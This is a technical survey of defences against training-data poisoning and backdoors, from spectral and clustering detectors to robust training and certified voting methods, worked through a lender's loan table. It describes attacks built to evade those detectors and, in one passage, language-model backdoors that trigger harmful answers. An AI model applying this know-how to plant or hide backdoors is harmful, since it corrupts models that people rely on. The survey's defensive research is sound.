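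The experiments added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L. In the main results, the backdoor worked on between 74% and 99.9% of triggered images before the defence. After deletion and retraining, its success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, even in a run where 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained.

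### SPECTRE

The method can fail when the clean examples differ more from one another than the poisoned examples differ from them. Suppose the clean points (5, 1) and (1, 5) move to (9, −3) and (−3, 9). The average stays at (4, 4), but the points now vary most along the other diagonal, so v becomes (1, −1)/√2. The two moved points score 72 each and the poisoned points score only 2, so all three deleted examples are clean.

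*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) fixes this by rescaling the representations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the altered example, the poisoned points then lie about 14 standard deviations from the centre of the clean points, while no clean point lies more than two away. A real defender doesn't know which points are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust estimator, which works even when some of the data are poisoned. For representations with 4,096 entries, the estimator needs far more examples than a class of 5,000 provides, so SPECTRE first compresses the representations to k dimensions.

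SPECTRE also changes the score. If h is a whitened representation and Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

τ = hᵀQh / tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here I is the identity matrix, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With α = 0, all directions count equally. With a very large α, only the direction with the largest variance counts, as in Spectral Signatures. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which handles poison spread over several directions. They choose the k that gives the highest average score, and identify the target class the same way.

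The tests used CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks labelled as deer. In some attacks, each poisoned training image carried one of several marks, and the test images carried all of them. This spreads the poison over more directions. The table gives the attack success rate in each case.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
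| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

Spectral Signatures does much worse here than in Tran and colleagues' own tests with 250 images, so its success evidently depends on details of the trigger and the network. With 125 poisoned images, it made the backdoor stronger because it deleted clean images instead. SPECTRE depends heavily on its robust estimator. Against the three-pixel trigger with 125 poisoned images, it removed 123 of them, but only 37 when Hayase and colleagues whitened with the ordinary covariance.

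### SCAn

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack against Activation Clustering, then proposes a new defence. In this targeted contamination attack (TaCT), the trigger works only on images from one source class. The attacker adds the trigger to images from that class and gives them the target label, then adds "cover" images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network has to combine the trigger with ordinary image features to fit these labels, so the activations of poisoned images come to resemble those of clean ones.

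Their defence, SCAn, assumes that examples vary around the centre of their class in the same way in every class, as faces of different people vary with pose and lighting. The defender estimates this shared variation, a covariance matrix S, mainly from a small clean set. For each class, an iterative algorithm then finds the best division into two groups with different averages but the same S. The test statistic is

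J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j) ]

where the sum runs over the representations r in the class, μ is the class average and μ_j the average of the group that r belongs to. A large J means that two groups fit much better than one. After rescaling J, Tang and colleagues measure how far each class lies from the median class, divide by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and treat any class above 7.39 as poisoned.

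The comparison covered 1,376 poisoned networks for German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes) and 320 for CIFAR-10. To catch 95% of the classes poisoned by TaCT, Activation Clustering also had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. At the same detection rate, SCAn flagged 0.15% and 0%. Against ordinary backdoors, neither method flagged any clean classes at that rate.

The comparison between classes cannot work on the lender's table because it has only two classes. Both lie equally far from the median, so each scores 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however much poison one contains. The lender would have to compare the values of J directly. Tang and colleagues did this in a test with dogs and fish, where the poisoned class had a far higher J than the clean one.

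### Beatrix

SCAn looks for two groups with different averages. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, point out that the averages reveal much less when every poisoned image has its own trigger, produced by a generator that the attacker trains. Their method, Beatrix, looks at how activations occur together. For example, two activations might rise together in clean images, while in triggered images one rises when the other falls. Each may have the same average in both groups, but the average of their product will differ.

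Beatrix collects these products in a Gram matrix. Each channel of a layer in an image network produces a map of activations, and the matrix entry for two channels is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations. Beatrix also computes versions of the matrix from activations raised to a higher power, which gives strong activations more weight. The defender uses about 30 clean images per class to find the median of each entry and a normal range that extends ten times the median deviation on either side. The score of a new image is the average amount by which its entries fall outside their ranges, and the defender can set the threshold so that 95% of clean images pass.

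Ma and colleagues measured how well each method finds the poisoned class using the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned classes found with the share of flagged classes that are poisoned. On 43 GTSRB networks with image-specific triggers, Beatrix scored 91.1%, SCAn 36.9% and Activation Clustering 11.1%. With fixed triggers, Beatrix scored 96.8% and SCAn 96.2%. Beatrix compares classes much as SCAn does, so for a text task with only two classes, Ma and colleagues screened individual comments instead. At a false positive rate of 5%, Beatrix caught 89.8% of comments with look-alike characters as the trigger and 75.2% of those with a generated sentence as the trigger.

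### Attacks on the separation itself

All these defences assume that poisoned and clean examples of the target class can be told apart by their representations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave early evidence against this. It tested Spectral Signatures on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. With 100 poisoned images among 800, the defence flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of the flagged images was poisoned.

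In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) attacked the assumption using only altered training data. They put the trigger on images from all classes, gave some the target label and left the correct labels on the others. The correctly labelled images penalise a network that relies on the trigger alone, so it has to use the rest of the image too.

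Those images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts faint or partial triggers in the training images and uses the full trigger at test time. In the blended version, each poisoned image contains half the pieces of a faint picture, and test images contain the whole picture, made more opaque. In the patch version, each poisoned image carries one of four faint patches, and test images carry two solid ones. Both versions used 150 images with the target label, about 3% of the target class in CIFAR-10. The blended version added 150 correctly labelled images, and the patch version added 300.

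The table gives the share of mislabelled poison that each defence removed, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

| Defence | BadNets | Blended attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | –, 99.9% | –, 76.5% | –, 97.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 100%, 1.1% | 0%, 76.0% | 0%, 97.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0%, 1.3% | 13.3%, 62.0% | 10.0%, 93.1% |
| SCAn | 99.1%, 1.0% | 0%, 78.2% | 0%, 97.5% |
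| SPECTRE | 100%, 0.8% | 6.9%, 69.0% | 0%, 94.8% |

At this poison rate, Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of the poison even from an ordinary blended attack, in which every triggered image has the target label. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in all six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, so its failure against the new attack is the clearest evidence that the new design works. The design depends on the correctly labelled images. Without them, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison from the new blended attack, and the attack's success rate fell to 9.1%.

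The attacks became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images grew to about 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled images. With a different network, VGG-16, Spectral Signatures still removed more than half of the poisoned images. The attacks also reduced the separation between poisoned and clean images without eliminating it. Qi and colleagues could still see a difference when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best linear boundary.

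*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies language models that reason in vectors instead of words. It proves that if the model's output step is linear, any backdoor with a high success rate must leave a linearly separable trace in the internal activations. It also found that a non-linear layer in one of these models compressed 98% of the detection signal. Even when the trace is linearly separable, a defender without labelled poisoned examples still has to find the boundary between poisoned and clean activations, which the four defences failed to do against Qi and colleagues' attacks.

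Researchers continue to use and adapt these methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies Spectral Signatures for models of program code. Every attack it tried could reach a 100% success rate, even at a 1% poisoning rate. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) considers separation a useful sign of many dirty-label attacks. It warns that clean-label and image-specific poison can imitate the target class, and recommends combining such filters with robust training and inspection of the finished model.

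### What the defender needs

All five methods require a neural network whose activations the defender can read. To clean a training set with them, the defender also needs the training data and has to train a network at least twice. The methods differ in their other requirements.

| Method | Estimate of the poison rate | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Only for judging groups by size | No |
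| Spectral Signatures | Yes | No |
| SPECTRE | Yes | No |
| SCAn | No | Yes; 1,000 images in the main comparison |
| Beatrix | No | Yes; about 30 images per class |

Overestimating the poison rate makes Spectral Signatures delete more clean rows, and underestimating it can leave poisoned rows in the data. If the lender assumes 1,000 poisoned rows, Spectral Signatures deletes 1,500 rows from each class. At best, that removes all the poison along with 2,000 clean rows. If the attacker wrote 2,000 poisoned rows, at least 500 of them remain. In Qi and colleagues' tests on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed 15% of the images, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

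Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which have no layers of activations. These lenders would need to find a substitute or train a neural network on the table just to inspect its activations.

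## Training methods that reduce what poisoned examples can teach

A lender that controls its own training run can also leave the table as it is and change how the model learns from it. The oldest such methods, TRIM and SEVER, suit simple models and defend against attacks on overall accuracy. Later methods defend against backdoors, and nearly all are designed for neural networks.

### TRIM

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues describe TRIM, a method for linear regression, in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. Suppose a table has N rows, of which n are clean and p are poisoned. TRIM looks for the model and the set of n rows that fit each other best:

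min over θ and I of L(D_I, θ), subject to |I| = n

Here I is a set of row numbers, D_I contains those rows, and L is the mean squared error, plus a penalty on large weights in some versions. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so TRIM starts by fitting a model to n random rows. It then repeatedly selects the n rows with the smallest errors under the current model and refits the model to them, stopping when the loss no longer changes.

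For example, a lender might charge 2 percentage points of extra interest for every $10,000 of debt. It wants to recover that slope of 2 from six loans, two of which an attacker has invented. An ordinary fit to all six gives a slope of 1.2. Suppose TRIM happens to start with the first, third, fourth and fifth loans in the table below, which give a slope of 1.24.

| Debt ($10,000s) | Extra interest (points) | Squared error at slope 1.24 | Squared error at slope 1.56 |
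|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.32 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.22 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.29 | 3.16 |
| 4 (poisoned) | 0 | 24.53 | 38.72 |
| 2 (poisoned) | 0 | 6.13 | 9.68 |

In the first round, the four loans with the smallest errors are three genuine ones and the second poisoned one. A fit to those four gives a slope of 1.56. In the second round, the four loans with the smallest errors are all genuine, and the fit gives the correct slope of 2.

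TRIM would have failed from a worse starting set. If it begins with both poisoned loans and the two smallest genuine ones, the slope is 0.4, the same four loans have the smallest errors, and the algorithm stops there. The defender also has to supply p. If the lender expects only one poisoned loan, the best set of five still includes one of the two, and the slope is 1.76.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that, on some set of (1 − α)n clean rows, where α = p/n, the best solution overall has a mean squared error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. For α = 20%, that factor is 1.25. TRIM can miss this best solution, and the proof doesn't cover the other solutions it may find. In tests on warfarin doses, house prices and Lending Club interest rates, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's at poison rates of 4% to 20%.

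Those attacks were all meant to raise the overall error. Against a backdoor, TRIM has the same weakness as the loss filter. Its random starting set would contain about 990 of the lender's 1,000 triggered rows. A model flexible enough to learn the trigger would fit those rows well, so TRIM would drop genuine loans instead.

### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, score each example by how it pulls on the model. The gradient ∇f_i(w) describes how the loss on example i would change if the parameters w changed slightly. At the end of training the gradients roughly cancel out, so a small group of poisoned examples can only have shifted the model if its gradients are large and point the same way. SEVER finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most, and computes

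τ_i = ((∇f_i(w) − ∇̄) · v)²

where ∇̄ is the average gradient. This is the Spectral Signatures score with gradients in place of latent representations, so it also works for models without layers, provided they have gradients. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, retrains, and repeats.

SEVER has a guarantee about overall loss. If the attacker controls a share ε of the data, and the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, SEVER very probably ends at a point where the gradient of the true loss is at most about σ√ε. This limit holds however many parameters the model has.

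Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER against Koh and colleagues' attack on the Enron spam data. With 1% poison, the worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences and 3% without poison. With 3% poison and two rounds of deletion, the error reached 13.5%, because the model classified some of the poison correctly at first. Those points had zero gradient, so SEVER could detect them only after it had deleted the other poisoned points. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less in every attack that had caused trouble. SEVER could miss loans that carry a backdoor trigger for the same reason, once the model has learned the trigger.

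Small classes make the method wasteful. SEVER deletes the same share of each class, and Diakonikolas and colleagues set that share high enough to catch poison that sits entirely in the smaller one. The share per round is

(n₊ + n₋) / min(n₊, n₋) · ε / r

where n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes and r is the number of rounds. The lender has about 14,000 rows labelled "defaulted" in a table of 100,000. With ε = 1% and two rounds, it would delete 3.6% of each class per round, or about 7,000 rows in all, to remove at most 1,000 poisoned ones.

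### Training with differential privacy

A defender can also limit every example's influence on the model without deciding which examples are suspicious. Differentially private training does this, though it was designed to protect the people whose records are in the data. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to that length. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and uses the result to update the model.

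The guarantee compares two tables, D and D′, that differ in one row. If A(D) is the model trained on D, then for any set S of possible models

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In this formula, ε measures how much one row can matter, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Let S be the set of all models that contain a working backdoor. If ε = 1 and we ignore δ, one poisoned row can multiply the chance that training produces a model in S by at most 2.7. For k rows the limit is e^(kε), so ten rows could multiply the chance by up to 22,000, raising it from one in a million to about 2%. For the lender's 1,000 poisoned rows, the limit is too large to guarantee anything. Proofs that cover a stated number of poisoned rows mostly rely instead on splitting the data, training a model on each part and combining the models' predictions by vote.

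The same weakness appears in a single training step. A batch of 1,000 loans contains about ten poisoned ones. If their gradients point the same way, they can push the model by 10C, while the noise in that direction is typically about C when σ = 1. A single poisoned row could push the model by only C, and only when it was in the batch.

The noise can still weaken a backdoor in practice, but it can also make the model much less accurate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, tuned the settings separately for each attack and reported the best results. With BadNets triggers on 5% of CIFAR-10, private training cut the attack success rate from 100% to 14.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 44.2%. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, a blended trigger still worked 84.2% of the time. Rare but legitimate examples probably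 suffer most, because they also need large gradients to change the model.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues exploit the speed at which networks learn a trigger. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. For six of the attacks, the training loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell slowly.

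Picking out the low-loss images early in ordinary training doesn't work well. When Li and colleagues set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 passes, only 26% of them carried the BadNets trigger. Their method, ABL, therefore changes the loss during those passes to

E[ sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ ]

where ℓ is the usual loss on one example, E is the average over examples and γ is 0.5. If an example's loss is above γ, training reduces it as usual. If it drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images hover around 0.5, but the network learns triggered images so fast that their loss falls well below it. With this change, every image in the isolated 1% was poisoned.

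The network has learned the backdoor by then. ABL then trains on all the images for 60 passes to recover accuracy. In the last 20 passes, it minimises the loss on the other images minus the loss on the isolated ones, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. Retraining without the isolated images left the attack success rate at 100%, because the other poisoned images, 9% of the original set, were still in the training data.

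| Training data, all at 10% poison | Attack success rate without ABL | With ABL | Clean accuracy without ABL | With ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 10 attacks | 97.7% | 7.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB, average of 5 attacks | 99.4% | 7.3% | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet subset, average of 4 attacks | 99.6% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

ABL did worse than average against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, attacks still succeeded 16% of the time with a blended trigger, 18% with triggers that differ from image to image, and 30% with a trigger made by mixing ordinary image features. At a 1% poison rate, like the lender's, ABL cut BadNets' success rate from 99.5% to 3.0%. At a 70% poison rate, it failed against two of four attacks, though nobody should train on data that heavily poisoned.

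ABL depends on the trigger being quick to learn. In Li and colleagues' tests, it stopped two clean-label attacks almost completely. However, *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that defences that use no clean data, including ABL, struggle against clean-label attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might keep the loss on poisoned examples high, and leave this to future work.

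The lender could not use ABL's settings unchanged. In a ten-class task, a network that guesses at random has a loss of 2.3, which can fall a long way before it reaches a γ of 0.5. But a model that simply gives every applicant an 86% chance of repaying already has a loss of 0.15 on every loan labelled "repaid". With γ at 0.5, ABL would push those losses up from the start. Even with a lower γ, the 1% of loans with the lowest loss might all belong to borrowers with spotless records.

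Later methods mostly refine the sorting. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists ASD, which repeatedly re-divides the data into clean and poisoned pools; PIPD, which reduces false positives in stages; and MCCI, a 2025 method that uses a causal model to separate triggers from true classes. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes confusion training, which mixes in clean examples with random labels. These disrupt what the network learns about ordinary features but not what it learns about the trigger, so the defender treats any example whose label the network still predicts as poisoned. This test would be much weaker with two classes, because a network that guesses gets about half of the clean labels right.

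### Decoupling-based training

Huang and colleagues train the network to learn its features without labels. In ordinary training, the target label causes the network to group triggered images together. Without labels, the network places a triggered image of a dog near other dog images, even if the image is labelled "cat".

The training has three stages. First, the network learns from the images without their labels, by giving similar representations to two altered copies of each image. The alterations also damage the trigger. Second, the defender freezes these features and trains only the final layers on the labelled data. The triggered dog now has a high loss, because its label doesn't match its dog-like features. The defender keeps the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss, unlike ABL, which treats low loss as a sign of poisoning, and removes the labels from the other half.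 Third, the defender trains the whole network on both halves, using a method that can also learn from unlabelled images.

The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, followed by clean accuracy.

| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Differential privacy | Decoupled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100%, 94.9% | 14.6%, 44.2% | 1.0%, 92.4% |
| Blended picture | 5% | 98.3%, 94.1% | 20.7%, 53.1% | 1.7%, 92.2% |
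| Warped image | 5% | 98.6%, 94.3% | 39.8%, 52.1% | 0.4%, 91.2% |
| Clean-label, with distorted images | 2.5% | 99.3%, 94.9% | 8.0%, 44.3% | 0.0%, 89.7% |

On the ImageNet subset, attack success rates fell below 0.4% with hardly any loss of accuracy. The defence also worked at a 20% poison rate. When Huang and colleagues learned the features with labels and left everything else unchanged, the BadNets backdoor worked every time, so most of the protection comes from the first stage, which learns features without labels. They also tested an adaptive attacker who had all the clean data and could replace the whole image with an optimised trigger. That attack worked 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.0% with it.

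The first stage is the harder one to apply to loans. A photograph is still recognisable after cropping or recolouring, but there is no equally safe way to alter a loan's amount, term or purpose, and altering only the other columns would leave the trigger intact. The second stage could also make the model less accurate on defaults, the smaller class. Even without poisoning, the lender's model gets 40% of defaults wrong. Many defaults would therefore have a high loss and lose their labels.

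### Proactive defensive backdoors

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, propose PDB, a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor that overrides the attacker's, without looking for poisoned examples. They argue that detection relies on assumptions, such as early learning of poisoned examples, that a sophisticated attack may violate, and that decoupled training takes a lot of computation.

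In PDB, a defence by Wei and colleagues, the defender adds its own trigger to each example in a small trusted set and changes each label y to h(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes. The defender then trains the network on the suspect data and these altered examples, giving the altered examples extra weight. When the model is in use, the defender adds the same trigger to every input and reverses the label change on every prediction. To keep attackers from copying the trigger, Wei and colleagues give its pixels values outside the range that a valid image can have. They compared PDB with five other training-time defences against seven attacks and report that it performed as well or better.

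At the lender, the trigger could be an extra column that applicants never see. The lender would set it to 1 on copies of its trusted rows and swap the labels on those copies. Later, it would set the column to 1 on every application and swap the model's answer. If a heavily indebted applicant uses the attacker's trigger, the model should then predict "repaid", which the lender would swap to "defaulted".

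If the attacker's trigger overrides the defender's instead, the model also predicts "repaid", and the lender still refuses the loan. The attack fails, but the lender would also refuse a good borrower with the same combination. The same can happen with more classes, because reversing the mapping always turns the target class into another one. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that the defender's trigger prevailed, and a tester should also check whether triggered inputs get their correct class. An attacker who knows about PDB could label the poisoned rows "defaulted", so that the swap turns the attacker's prediction into "repaid". With two classes there is only one possible swap, so the attacker would not have to guess it.

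### Decoys and language-model fine-tuning

Some recent defences let a disposable part of the network learn the backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a small branch beside the main network that connects the input directly to the final classifier. During the first passes through CIFAR-10, the branch responded more strongly to triggers than the main network did and was less accurate on clean images. The defender removes the branch after training and never needs clean data.

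For each example, the method gives more weight to whichever branch is less certain, the shortcut or the main network. This lets the main network learn clean images that the shortcut learned first, but it can also let the main network learn the poisoned ones. To keep the backdoor out of the main network, Zhu and colleagues add loss terms that push the two branches towards different features and predictions. Complex triggers are harder to keep out because the main network may learn them before the shortcut does. Zhu and colleagues tested the method against ten attacks on four image datasets and report that it outperformed ten other defences.

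Similar decoys already existed for language models. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a "honeypot" module that absorbs the backdoor while a company fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further on the company's own data. Zhu and colleagues consider fine-tuning the easier case because a model that starts out clean already separates poisoned examples from ordinary ones to some degree.

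*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) changes only the text accompanying the fine-tuning data. Its poisoned dataset taught a model to give harmful answers whenever a certain token appeared in the user's message. During training, the defender added an instruction telling the model to be malicious only when the message contained an unusual token. Once the instruction was removed, the model largely ignored the trigger, even though the defender had neither named the token nor identified the poisoned examples. Telling the model to be malicious without mentioning a trigger worked much less well, so the defender has to guess both what the backdoor does and roughly what sets it off.

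## Certificates: proving that a few poisoned examples cannot change a prediction

The evidence for most of the defences described so far comes from experiments, and several of these defences failed once an attacker designed poison to get past them. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that one prediction would stay the same after any changes to at most a stated number of training examples.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) point out in *BagFlip* that the guarantee also holds if the lender's table is already poisoned. As long as the table contains no more poisoned rows than the certified number, the clean table would have led to the same prediction. The lender can therefore compute certificates from the table it has. A certificate shows only that poisoning within this limit did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

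### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get their proof from a vote. Their method, DPA, has three steps.

First, a hash function, which turns data into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each training example to one of k parts. The rule may use only the example itself, so adding or deleting one example can't move any other to a different part. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.

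Second, the defender trains one model on each part. Training on the same examples must always produce the same model, so the defender sorts the examples beforehand and fixes the random seed. Any learning algorithm that meets this condition works, including decision trees. Third, all k models classify the new input, and the class with the most votes wins. If classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

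One added or deleted row changes one part, and so at most one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for another class c′, the prediction survives any

ρ = ⌊ min over c′ ≠ c of (n_c − n_c′ − t) / 2 ⌋

additions and deletions. Here t is 1 if c′ wins ties against c and 0 if it doesn't, and the outer brackets mean rounding down.

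Suppose the lender splits its 100,000 loans into 250 parts of about 400 and trains one model on each. For one applicant, 160 models vote "defaulted" and 90 vote "repaid". Switching 35 votes from "defaulted" to "repaid" would produce a tie at 125 each. If ties go to "defaulted", the lender still refuses the loan, so the certified number is 35. If ties go to "repaid", it is 34.

Levine and Feizi count an edit to a row as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the edited row may belong in a different part from the original. The lender's certificate therefore covers only 17 edited rows.

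Even 35 rows are only 0.035% of the table, while backdoor tests commonly poison 1%. The lender's attacker edited 1,000 rows, or about four in each part, so the attacker may influence every model. Using more models would raise the limit, but even a unanimous vote of k models certifies at most k/2 changes. To cover 1,000 edits, the lender would need at least 4,000 models that all agreed. Each would be trained on 25 loans, of which three or four ended in default.

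### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually report certified accuracy at r changes, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates cover at least r changes. An attacker who makes up to r changes can't reduce accuracy on the test inputs below this share.

Levine and Feizi's results show that using more models can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 50 models voting together were 70.2% accurate without poison, and certified accuracy was still 50% at nine changes among 50,000 images. With 250 models, accuracy without poison dropped to 55.7%, and certified accuracy fell to 50% at only five changes. Each of the 250 models learned from about 200 images and was right 35% of the time on its own. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from few examples, and 1,200 models voting together were 95.9% accurate on them. Their certified accuracy fell to 50% only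 at 448 changes among 60,000 images.

The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, this version with 1,000 models was 89.0% accurate and had a certified accuracy of 50% at 392 flipped labels. For handwritten ones and sevens, Levine and Feizi gave each model a single label. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, then let each labelled image vote on which cluster was which digit. This method was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. It depends on the digits forming two clean clusters, and the lender's good and bad borrowers overlap far too much for that.

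Certified accuracy understates how well a model would do against a single attack, because it assumes the attacker can choose different poison for each test input. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give the example of an attacker who can change either of two predictions but not both. Certified accuracy, which they call the "certified fraction", is then 0%, although one prediction always survives. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, instead compute the largest number of predictions that one set of poisoned examples can change.

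### Bagging and overlapping parts

Bagging is an older voting method that trains each model on a random sample, or bag, of the training data. The same row can appear in several bags, or more than once in one bag. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also gives certificates. Suppose the attacker edits r of n rows, each bag holds m rows, and the top two classes receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the vote. The prediction survives if

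p₁ − p₂ > 2 · [1 − (1 − r/n)^m]

The part in square brackets is the probability that a bag contains at least one edited row. In the worst case, the vote of every such bag moves from the winner to the runner-up. Jia and colleagues proved that certifying a larger number requires an assumption about the learning algorithm.

With bags of 400 loans and a vote of 64% to 36%, the formula gives 37 edited rows, compared with 17 for DPA. An edit counts only once here because the edited row appears in the same bags as the original. However, the formula needs the exact vote shares over all possible bags, which the lender can only estimate. With 1,000 bags and 99.9% confidence, allowing for sampling error would reduce the 37 to the low twenties.

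On handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples out of 60,000. On the easier task of telling ones from sevens, they reached 96.95% at 50 poisoned examples, where earlier certificates based on differential privacy or random flips gave 0%. Each test set had at most a 0.1% chance of containing any wrong certificate.

DPA does better than bagging on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report that DPA's certified accuracy is more than 46% with 10 poisoned examples and about 34% with 20, compared with less than 40% and 25% for bagging and similar random methods. DPA's certificates also have no chance of being wrong, whereas with bagging the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows as a deployed model handles more inputs.

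Wang and colleagues then improved DPA with Finite Aggregation, which divides the data into k·d small parts and trains k·d models, each on d of the parts. DPA assumes that every poisoned row reaches a model that votes for the winning class. Finite Aggregation instead checks how the d models that share a part voted. If some of them already vote for the runner-up, poison in that part can do less damage. The table compares certified accuracy for the two methods.

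| Dataset | k | DPA accuracy without poison | Additions and deletions | DPA | Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.8% | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% | 20 | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% | 50 | 13.6% | 15.8% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 88.8% | 10 | 74.2% | 76.3% |

The improvement is modest for the cost, since Finite Aggregation trained 16 or 32 times as many models.

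### Covering the trigger as well

All the certificates above are for one fixed input. If the lender certifies a refusal for an applicant who wants $5,000 over 36 months, the proof doesn't cover the same person asking for $7,350 over 42 months for home repairs. To cover both applications, Zhang and colleagues define robustness to backdoors as

A(D̃, x̃) = A(D, x)

for every allowed poisoned table D̃ and every allowed triggered input x̃. A(D, x) is the prediction for input x after training on D.

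The usual tool for such proofs is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the noisy versions of the original and altered data are similar, so the vote can't differ much. *RAB* (2020) applies this to the training set by making many noisy copies of it, training a classifier on each, and taking a vote. The paper describes this as the first certified result against backdoors.

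The certificates are small because the attacker's changes add up over the whole training set. Suppose the attacker moves each of m training examples, and the test input, by a distance of at most ε. The total distance is ε√(m + 1). With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction survives if

ε√(m + 1) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the winning class's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 99.9% of the models agree, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.1. To cover 1,000 poisoned loans, the lender would have to add noise to every column with a standard deviation about ten times the whole length of the trigger, which would leave little to learn from. Levine and Feizi note that the largest certificate RAB reported for ones and sevens allowed a total distance of 2 over 13,007 images, where 1 is the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

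BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, needs less noise because it first draws a bag, which contains few of the poisoned rows. It then randomly changes some of the values and labels in the bag and some of the values in the test input. The proof holds even for the worst learning algorithm that would produce the observed votes.

| Group of random draws | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data |
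|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 40% |

Suppose 95% of the draws from clean data lead to the answer "defaulted". In the worst case, these are the draws that poisoning makes rarest: all of A, all of B and half of C. With poisoned data, the same draws have a probability of 10% + 50% + 20% = 80%, which is still a majority, so the prediction does not change.

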